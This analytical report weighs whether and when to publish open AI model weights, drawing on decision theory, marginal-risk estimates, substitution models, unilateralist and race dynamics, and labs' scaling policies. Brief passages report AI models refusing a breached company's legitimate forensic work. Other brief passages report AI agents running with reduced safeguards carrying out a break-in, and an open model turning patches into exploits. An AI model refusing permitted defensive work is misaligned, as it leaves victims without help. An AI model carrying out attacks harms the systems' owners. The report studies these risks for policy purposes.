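The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. In that sense, withholding model weights is as irreversible as publishing them, so irreversibility gives no reason to choose one over the other.

Sunstein separates two more useful meanings of irreversibility. Economists care about whether an act closes off later choices, while some environmental ethicists care about losing things that are different in kind from anything that could replace them. In the economists' sense, publishing the weights is clearly less reversible than withholding them.

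But withholding can also close off choices. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that reversibility is a matter of degree and that delay can make someone miss an opportunity. In the example, suppose that publishing might lose all its value during the test, perhaps because users settle on a rival's model. Testing first would still be better than releasing now as long as the chance of this was below about 51%.

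That margin is wide because a dangerous release in this example is four times as bad as a safe one is good. If the harm were only 100, releasing now would be worth 70 and testing first 64.35, so publishing at once would be the better choice, even though it can't be undone. Publishing also does less harm if a rival is about to publish a similar model anyway, which the example assumes will not happen.

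### What "Real Option AI" adds on release timing

*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) applies the theory of investment options to AI companies' releases. It mathematically models a familiar pattern in which a company is quiet for a while, makes a string of small updates and occasionally releases something much larger.

In the model, a firm's technical and reputational standing drifts up and down at random, and only the firm can observe it directly. The firm can respond with a patch, such as a fine-tuned version or a price change, which is cheap and easy to undo, or with a pivot, such as a new base model, which costs more and is harder to undo.

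Because each change has a fixed cost, the firm waits while its standing stays within a certain band. It issues a patch if its standing falls to the bottom of the band and pivots if its standing rises to the top. Each change immediately moves its standing to a target inside the band. Buhai proves that this policy is optimal under the paper's assumptions and that only one set of limits and targets satisfies them. In standard examples, higher fixed costs widen the band, so the firm tolerates more drift before acting and makes bigger changes when it does.

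The firm also chooses how often to publish test results and other evidence about its product. Customers adopt the product once their estimate of it is high enough. Just before that point, a bad result could delay adoption for some time, while a good one could hardly speed it up much, so the firm does best to announce a short silence. Buhai also finds that short silences around a patch or pivot make it easier for the firm to commit to a clear policy instead of wavering between acting and waiting.

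Debt can also distort the timing of pivots. If the firm defaults, its new owner may have to pay to switch to the better version of the product, and the value lost to the distortion is at most the expected cost of that switch. If a new owner could make a patch for free, debt does not affect when the firm issues patches.

These results explain why even a company with a finished product might reasonably wait, but they can't be used to estimate how much a safety test is worth. Buhai's firm already knows its own standing, and only outsiders learn anything. The developer in the example would wait only to find out whether its model is dangerous.

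The paper measures welfare as the firm's value plus the benefit to its customers, which leaves out people harmed by misuse. This omission matters for its proposal that regulators allow short silences if companies announce them in advance. Customers may lose little from a brief pause in test results. But with open weights, the days before publication are the last time an outsider's warning could change the decision, so people who might be harmed could lose a great deal from the same pause.

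Buhai uses "irreversible" to describe the cost of switching a product after a takeover, which is narrower than a release that nobody can recall. Buhai treats a fine-tuned version as a reversible patch, which makes sense for a hosted model but not for published weights. The paper leaves competition between several firms to future work. It estimates nothing from real releases, but it sets out how researchers could test its predictions, such as that companies will publish fewer results just before a major release.

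### Choosing without probabilities

The example's calculation relied on a 0.15 probability of danger. A new kind of model may have no track record from which to estimate that probability. When people cannot assign probabilities to what might happen, economists call the situation Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. Several decision rules do not require probabilities.

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. An option's regret is how far its result falls short of what would have been best in hindsight, and minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The table applies both rules to the example, assuming that the probability of danger is unknown but the test's error rates are known, so the results for testing first are averages over those errors.

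| Option | Result if safe | Result if dangerous | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −400 | −400 | 400 |
| Test first | 81 | −120 | −120 | 120 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Under maximin, the developer never releases, because every other option could turn out worse than 0. The rule is most appealing when the worst case is catastrophic and avoiding it means giving up little. Its weakness is that it considers only the worst case, so the answer would be the same even if a safe release were worth a million or everyone agreed that danger was extremely unlikely.

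Sunstein discusses these problems in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, which mentions artificial intelligence as a possible application. Trying to eliminate the worst case can be a serious mistake if it imposes high costs, gives up large benefits or possible "miracles", or creates new, uncertain risks. New risks are a particular problem here because the table assumes that never releasing is worth 0. If withholding a safe model could lead to a loss greater than 120, perhaps because defenders lacked it when they needed it, maximin would favour testing first.

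Minimax regret counts missed benefits, but in the example it also leads to never releasing. A developer that never releases the model will regret at most 100, the benefit it misses if the model is safe. A developer that tests first will regret 120 on average if the model is dangerous, because the test misses three in ten dangerous models. Testing first becomes the better choice once the test catches more than 75% of dangerous models, since that average regret then falls below 100. This threshold is much higher than the 27% that was enough when the developer knew the probability of danger.

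The developer also has to know the test's error rates. If it does not, it has to allow for a dangerous model passing, which would mean a regret of 400. Under minimax regret, the best choice is then never to release if the test might miss a dangerous model.

A well-known objection to minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the answer. Suppose the developer could also publish the model with all its training code, which would be worth 130 if the model is safe and −500 if it is dangerous. The developer would reject this option under the rule because its largest regret is 500. But adding it raises the best possible result for a safe model from 100 to 130. Never releasing then has a largest regret of 130, compared with 120 for testing first, so the developer should test first under the rule, even though the possible results of testing and withholding are the same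 as before. Defenders of the rule can reply that regret naturally depends on what else one could have done. That may be true of how people feel, but it is an odd basis for deciding whether to publish a model that could harm others.

The precautionary principle is less exact than either rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes a widely used version from the Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement of 1992. Under that version, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This would support a cost-effective test before release, but it does not settle how much delay is acceptable or what to do about a model that passes.

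Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require whoever creates a risk to show that it is acceptable. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) rejects these versions as "paralyzing" because every course of action, including doing nothing, creates some risk. If publishing might help attackers and withholding might leave defenders without a tool, a strict demand for proof of safety rules out both. Supporters could answer that the principle is meant to restrain only whoever introduces the new danger, but they would then need to argue separately that harm from withholding should count for less.

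Sunstein tried to keep what was sensible in the idea by proposing two narrower principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). The Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle applies when a harm would be irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is. They should then pay for an "option" to prevent it later, which returns to Arrow and Fisher's argument. In the example, the developer gets this option by testing first, but testing delays release and wrongly holds back some safe models. It is hard to know how much of this loss to accept, because the limit of about 44 on the cost of delay was calculated from the probability of danger and cannot be set without one.

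The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against the worst case. One of Sunstein's reasons is that people fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. In the example, if a dangerous release were worth −4,000 instead of −400, the ordinary calculation would favour never releasing unless the test caught about 89% of dangerous models. A realistic figure for the harm is enough to reach that answer without a special rule. Sunstein's other reason is that under uncertainty, unlike risk, the probabilities are unknown, so this calculation can't be made. But extra precautions can still carry large costs and create new dangers, so his objections to maximin apply here too.

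Developers usually know more than these rules assume. A developer that cannot defend a 15% probability of danger may still be able to defend a range. With the original payoffs and test, testing first has the highest average value whenever that probability is between about 6% and 40%. Below that range it is better to release now, and above it never to release. So two people who put the probability at 10% and 30% can still agree to run the test if they roughly agree about the harm, the benefit and how good the test is.

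## Does withholding help if others will publish a similar model?

If a rival is about to publish a similar model, withholding a model prevents only the harm that people could not do with the rival's. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing technology makes possible. Even if a model's phishing emails look alarming, it has almost no marginal risk for phishing if free tools write them just as well.

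Kapoor and colleagues applied the idea to threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons and found too little research to say how large the marginal risk was. They also concluded that earlier studies disagreed partly because each had examined a different part of the problem under different assumptions.

The answer also depends on whether the model is compared with hosted models or with models anyone can already download. In July 2026, days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model's hacking skills. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average. The best American hosted models averaged 28.5 steps, and GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model for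 hacking, reached step 11. On this test, K3 could do nothing that hosted models couldn't already do, but it got six steps further than the best model previously available to download.

The fairer comparison depends on the attacker. The evaluators had switched off the hosted models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer cannot do, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. GLM-5.2 is the relevant alternative for a criminal who can't get past a provider's filters. A spy agency that can steal a model or defeat its filters may already have something better than K3.

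### Many small steps

Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If every new open model raised expected harm by 10% over the previous one (an invented figure), ten developers in a row could truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet expected harm would rise to about 2.6 times its starting level.

Developers also choose their own baselines. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), mature safety-critical industries usually judge risk against fixed criteria for how likely and how severe a harm may be, while AI developers increasingly judge it against a baseline and have not agreed on which one to use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) says that Google DeepMind's safety policy now lets the company justify deploying a model by how little risk it adds relative to competitors' models. If several companies do this, each can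 cite the others' models to justify deploying its own.

The framework by Tse and colleagues has a related weakness. They propose outside audits and the most intensive testing when an open model exceeds the best closed ones, and lighter measures when it is well below them. This saves effort on harmless models, but the best closed models keep improving, so a model that would have needed an audit in April could qualify for lighter measures by December with its abilities unchanged. Tse and colleagues themselves warn that a comparison on release day does not show how much harm a model will do later, because others can fine-tune it.

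One remedy is to also compare each model with everything that was public on a fixed date, such as the start of the year. A government needs that comparison to decide how much risk to accept from all developers together. It is less useful to a single developer, whose refusal to publish may achieve little if nine others publish. The marginal comparison is the right one for that developer, provided it counts everything the release causes, including later models. When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, it also published six smaller models trained to imitate R1. Commey argues that this made it easier for several kinds of user to obtain comparable reasoning models. A developer that publishes because it considers a rival's next model inevitable may help bring that model about.

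Withholding is more likely to help if the rival has only announced its model than if people can already download it, because an announced model may arrive late or with the dangerous ability removed.

### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. In tests of models from January to September 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

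AISI matched each new open model to the earlier closed model that performed most like it, then measured the time between their release dates. It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a technically minded beginner could solve to eight that need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, at all four levels of difficulty. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability.

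In the second kind of test, models attacked simulated networks. One of these attacks, later used to test K3, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, AISI estimates. On these networks, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The networks also lack active defenders, and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. When a model stalls, the result doesn't show whether it lacked the hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

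AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance. It also cautions that the estimate covers only hacking and does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Newer figures do not show the gap closing steadily. K3 beat GLM-5.2 in July, but in 41 tasks it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best closed models achieved it in an average of 20. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October, using an index from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its method differs from AISI's, so the higher figure need not mean that the gap has grown.

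Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months between open and closed models in general ability for the first part of 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures each open model's lag from the release of the first public closed model with the same score to the day the open model's weights became public. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

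| Estimate | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Leading open models since January | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

A closed laboratory that is considering publishing its best model can use these lags to estimate roughly how long withholding it would keep a similar model from the public. A developer that already leads among open models has to look at the next open release instead. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.3's weights, Moonshot would have published K3.1 Pro 68 days later. K3.1 Pro would have been a good substitute for most work, but perhaps not for hacking, because Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from its training data.

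Someone who steals a closed model also waits less time than the lag, and someone without the necessary hardware waits longer. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card took up to a year to match the frontier.

### Whom withholding delays

Commey built an economic model around these differences that divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, train an imitation on a hosted model's answers, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign release. Distributed defenders are the many software maintainers and organisations that protect themselves, and they often lack those ways to get a model. Opportunistic adversaries misuse a model mainly when it is easy to get.

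Each of the first two groups has a substitution rate, λ, and waits 1/λ years on average for an adequate substitute. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait about 1.05 and 1.43 years on average. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, its rate is the sum of the rates for each route.

While a developer withholds its model, then, the faster group has the capability for longer. Commey measures this as the expected time a group spends with access, counting later years for less:

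access time = λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))

Here ρ is the yearly discount rate, 0.35 in the illustration. A group's access time rises with its λ, so restriction gives adversaries more access time than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. At the illustrative rates, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90 (calculated here from Commey's formula). Publishing the weights removes the difference because both groups can get the model immediately.

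Publishing also adds less to a group that would soon have found a substitute anyway. After t years, it has raised a group's expected capability by

q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that group. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing adds 0.39q to adversaries' expected capability after one year and 0.50q to defenders' (also calculated here).

The prospect that others will publish a similar model does not alone justify release, because publishing may still help adversaries more than defenders. This can happen when defenders would find substitutes sooner, as in one of Commey's examples, where publishing adds about 3.7 times as much to the adversary as to the defender. It can also happen when the model is far more useful for attack. In another example, the model is five times as useful to the adversary as to the defender, and publishing helps the adversary more even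 though the adversary would have found a substitute sooner.

If opportunistic adversaries have no other way to get a comparable model, publishing one gives them its full capability. Release can therefore increase the number of attacks even as it narrows the gap between strong and weak groups, because more people of every kind have a dangerous tool.

### When release becomes the better choice

Commey adds up these effects, along with the ordinary benefits of open access and the permanent losses that a release may cause. In the simplest version, the case for publishing always grows stronger as adversaries become faster at finding substitutes. There may be a threshold rate, λ*, above which publishing is better than keeping the model under control:

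λ* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ)

θ is the net loss from publishing if adversaries would never obtain a substitute, divided by the harm they would do if they had the capability from the start. If θ is 0.5, publishing is better when adversaries would otherwise wait less than about 2.9 years on average for a substitute. If θ is 0.8, the limit is about nine months (both figures calculated here with Commey's discount rate).

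If θ is 1 or more, withholding is better even if every sophisticated adversary already has a substitute, because casual misuse or permanent losses outweigh the benefits of release. If θ is below zero, publishing is better even if no adversary would ever find a substitute. The argument that others will publish a similar model anyway is therefore incomplete without estimates of the other effects. The threshold θ falls when wider participation makes defence more productive, provided that publishing reaches enough additional defenders.

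Commey also compared four policies numerically, assuming that a large capability gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionately more harm than a small one. The comparison covers 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including the substitution rates, the amount of casual misuse and the benefits of openness.

| Policy | What the developer does | Share of combinations in which it is best |
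|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | Publishes at once with default safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | Gives selected defenders the model, then publishes the weights | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | Keeps the model hosted or gated | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Publishes at once with few safeguards | 6.8% |

These shares are not probabilities, because Commey chose the input ranges to illustrate competing effects rather than estimating them from data. Commey warns that the results depend heavily on these ranges. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones, where safeguarded open weights are best in 33.4%. Many of the results are also close. The defender-first window has a negligible lead in 118 of the 642 combinations where it is best.

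The amount of casual misuse and the assumed benefits of openness both affect the results more than adversaries' speed does. Controlled access wins in 2.5% of combinations in the quarter with the least casual misuse and 38.2% in the quarter with the most. Its share changes much less between the slowest adversaries and the fastest, from 25.3% to 12.9%. Two people who agree on how soon a rival will catch up can therefore still disagree about release.

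Safeguarded weights do much better than minimally restricted ones even though Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards. For the starting values, Commey assumes that the safeguards deter 62% of casual misuse and make defenders 13% less effective. The 62% may be too high, since casual users can download copies whose refusals someone else has already removed.

At those starting values, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, which is only slightly better than publishing at once with safeguards. Commey cautions against treating that length as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum the model allows.

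### Giving defenders a head start

A defender-first window works only if the selected defenders get their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. Commey gives the probability as

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which the defenders deploy protection, λ is the adversaries' substitution rate and τ is the length of the window in years. The first part is the probability that defenders would beat adversaries if the window never closed. The second accounts for the deadline.

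Commey's illustrative deployment rate is 2.5 a year, so defenders need about 146 days on average. The probabilities below are this report's own calculations, not results from Commey's paper. They apply the formula to that deployment rate and an adversary rate of 0.95.

| Window | Probability of success | A real interval of that length |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 0.07 | Kimi K3, announcement to weights |
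| 14 days | 0.09 | GLM-5.3, announcement to weights |
| 30 days | 0.18 | |
| 143 days | 0.54 | Announcement of Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3's weights |
| 1 year | 0.70 | |
| No deadline | 0.72 | |

K3's eleven days did not give defenders a head start, because anyone could use the hosted model. GLM-5.3's two weeks came closer to doing so. Z.ai used them for a safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

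In a short window, the defenders' speed matters most. A 30-day window succeeds with probability 0.18, which would rise only to 0.19 if adversaries had no chance of finding a substitute. It would rise to 0.61 if defenders needed one month on average instead of nearly five. Faster adversaries matter more in long windows. If they found a substitute after five and a half months on average, the middle of AISI's range, the probability of success would fall from 0.70 to 0.53 for a one-year window, but only from 0.18 to 0.17 for a 30-day window.

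The real probabilities for short windows may be even lower. Under the formula, some defenders finish almost immediately, but in practice people need time to write, test and install a repair. The formula also covers only one representative deployment and ignores faulty repairs and leaks by the selected defenders. Commey therefore suggests tying a window to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, because a fixed period may pass without anyone becoming safer.

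Some defenders can fix bugs very quickly. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had early access to Mythos Preview. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 over the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the increase to both more capable models and Mozilla's better techniques for directing them. A small organisation might have got much less out of the same model.

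Until users install a repair, it can also show attackers where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to study Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned such fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. So an open model can shorten the time defenders have even after they find and repair a flaw.

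Events after GLM-5.3's release are harder to interpret. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits a prediction Lambert made a little over a month after Z.ai published the weights. He had seen little public evidence of new harm and concluded that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". By the end of that month, Lambert still largely held his view, but he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

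The quiet first month could mean that people had exaggerated the danger, which is his view, or that the danger was real and defenders had used their 143 days well. The October disclosures don't settle the matter either, because they count flaws that people reported, often so that someone could fix them, and even a critical flaw may never have been used in an attack.

### When hosted models refused a defender

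When Hugging Face investigated its July 2026 break-in, it had to use its own copy of GLM-5.2 because the filters on hosted models could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identified the hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused a large part of the work. Hugging Face saw a second advantage in running the model itself, because the attacker's data and the credentials mentioned in it never left the company's systems.

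In Commey's terms, Hugging Face already had a substitute for the hosted models. This mattered because a defender without the staff or hardware to run GLM-5.2 would have had to either persuade a provider to lift its filters or do the analysis more slowly.

The incident is limited evidence for either side of the debate. The OpenAI agents behind the attack were running with reduced safeguards, and Commey notes that an unreleased research model carried out most of it. Published weights did not cause the attack, and there is no sign that publishing more of them would have prevented it. Nobody ran the same logs through hosted and open models under matched conditions, so we cannot estimate from this incident how often filters block defenders or how quickly a provider could have made an exception.

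People also disagree about how widely the lesson applies. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Hugging Face is an AI company with its own engineers and processors, so its success is weak evidence of what a hospital could do with the same model.

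Commey suggests two ways to help such victims without publishing a more capable model. A provider could offer identified responders an emergency mode with looser filters, isolated workspaces and a record of everything they do. Or an organisation could keep a vetted model on its own machines, and that model need not be publicly downloadable. Hugging Face likewise advises defenders to choose and test a model of their own before an attack.

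## What goes wrong when each developer decides alone and in a hurry?

A dangerous model can reach the public even if most developers would have held it back, because only one of them has to publish. Suppose five developers have each trained a similar model that is too dangerous to release. Each wants what is best for everyone and tests its model independently, with a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 41%. With ten equally careful developers it would be 65%.

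Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, compare deciding alone on behalf of a group to bidding in an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. When anyone can act, the person with the most optimistic estimate decides. If each of N people independently has a probability p of wrongly thinking a harmful act beneficial, the chance that somebody goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Random errors are enough to cause a harmful release, even if nobody is selfish or biased. Developers also profit from releasing, which probably makes them more likely to err toward release.

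Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a publication that nobody could take back. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, thought this secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and published it. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong.

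### When developers make the same mistakes

The 41% figure assumes that the five developers make their mistakes independently, but in practice they read the same research and may use the same public tests. If all five always reached the same verdict, the chance of a wrong release would be 10%. If they shared a verdict half the time and judged independently otherwise, it would be about 25%.

Agreement among developers is also less reassuring when they tend to make the same mistakes. The table compares four ways of deciding, assuming each developer also has a 10% chance of judging a safe model dangerous.

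| Who decides | Dangerous model published, independent verdicts | Dangerous model published, verdict shared half the time | Safe model withheld by all, independent verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer alone | 41% | 25% | 0.001% |
| One developer for all five | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 5% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 5% | 41% |

A majority vote works very well if the developers judge independently, but much less well if they tend to make the same mistakes. If five companies all trust the same flawed test, their vote is no better than one company's judgment. Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic developer can then block a good release.

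### Pooling evidence, adjusting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues propose that anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone, and they describe three ways to do it.

The simplest remedy is for developers to share evidence and reasoning before deciding. Connor Leahy held back his copy of GPT-2 after such talks. But people may still disagree after seeing the same evidence, and sometimes the evidence is dangerous to share. For example, a developer that has found a new way to make a model help with a biological weapon cannot simply circulate the details.

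A developer can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. It asks what it would believe about the AI model if it were the most optimistic of all the developers, because its decision matters only in that case. In one version of the mathematical model of the curse, if only one person could act, they should go ahead when the estimated benefit is above zero, but if four people could act, each should go ahead only when their estimate is at least as large as a typical error. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* therefore argues that the curse does not affect every kind of agent. To make this calculation, a developer needs to know how many others could act and how their errors relate to its own, which it rarely does.

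The third way is to let the group decide, either by holding a vote or by following an existing law or custom. A developer can still believe the others are wrong, as long as it follows their decision. If a vote is impractical, the developer can estimate how the others would vote and act on that.

All of these can stop good releases too. Suppose each of the five developers is overcautious and has a 40% chance of judging a safe model dangerous. If they decide alone, all five will withhold it only 1% of the time, but a majority vote will block it 32% of the time. The result also depends on who votes. Five companies might not weigh the interests of hospitals or small software firms that want the model, or of people an attacker could harm with it.

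A broader objection is that, historically, people acting alone may have done more good than harm overall. Bostrom and colleagues admit this, and also that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, admissions that *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises. But they also suggest that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that past societies may have been so hostile to dissent that a bias towards acting alone was a useful correction. That correction seems less necessary for model weights, since competition already pushes developers to publish. Publishing a dangerous model also can't be undone, whereas later astronomers could have corrected Galileo if he had been wrong.

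### How a close rival reduces care

A developer may also take less care as its rivals catch up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

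A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which with n teams is one race in n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

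s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, so the risk is 80%. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, and the risk with five teams falls to 60%.

A rival's progress matters most directly when teams know each other's capabilities. The most capable team then wins with a safety level equal to its lead over the second team, divided by e. If it were any safer, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake it. At e = 1, if the lead shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, so does the leader's safety level. If μ is also 1, knowing everyone's capabilities raises the average risk from 50% to 67% for two teams and from 80% to 83% for five. Publishing test scores could have this effect, although Armstrong and colleagues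 note that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build trust.

These percentages do not estimate real risk, because the model assumes that there is one winner, that only the winner's precautions matter and that precautions always slow a team down. Open-weight releases differ on each point. Several developers can publish similar models, each release can do harm, and a company that comes second loses some customers but not the whole market. Some customers may also prefer a safer product.

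People who work at the leading laboratories describe this kind of pressure. In July 2026 more than 1,200 of them, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). In their statement they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to the Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). A request alone achieved little in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all laboratories to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused.

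Competition can also reward developers for being careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic's safety practices attract recruits. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and he says those companies then become more interested in it. This is a chief executive's account of his own firm. Investors also do not always react badly to caution. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced in November 2026 that it was delaying its next model, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

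### Promises made before the pressure arrives

A developer can try to resist a race by promising beforehand to stop at a certain point. But the developer has the most to lose by keeping that promise when a careless rival is close behind, which is also when it has its best excuse for breaking it.

Anthropic made such a promise in 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the promise as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks below acceptable levels. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general pledge to pause. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

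Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, gives a fuller reason, arguing that overall risk depends on every developer and that if one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", which means it loosened the promise before the promise had been tested.

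The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a significant lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead.
- If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

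None of these requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, the situation in which the race model predicts developers will take the least care. The "highly capable" condition is also hard to meet, since it covers only models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or that are dramatically speeding up AI progress. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and it clarified in an April revision that it remains free to do so.

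OpenAI took a different approach when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. OpenAI has since added a second policy to meet European law, but it still uses the Preparedness Framework, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*. It slowed work on Astra under the Preparedness Framework in August 2026.

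OpenAI's clause keeps the promise but allows a public exception, whereas Anthropic now promises less. The exception's advantage is that outsiders can see when OpenAI uses it. But OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met, and, as with marginal risk, two companies could each cite the other as justification. The third condition is hard to satisfy for open weights because a second downloadable model may reach people who could not use the first.

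The argument for Anthropic's change is that a promise nobody expects a company to keep gives false reassurance, while the argument against it is that a demanding promise was one of the few things that could have slowed a close race. Later events give some support to both views. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks without a matching promise from its rivals, so a company can sometimes wait alone. But the delay applies only to the release of new models, and Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

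### Working to an announced date

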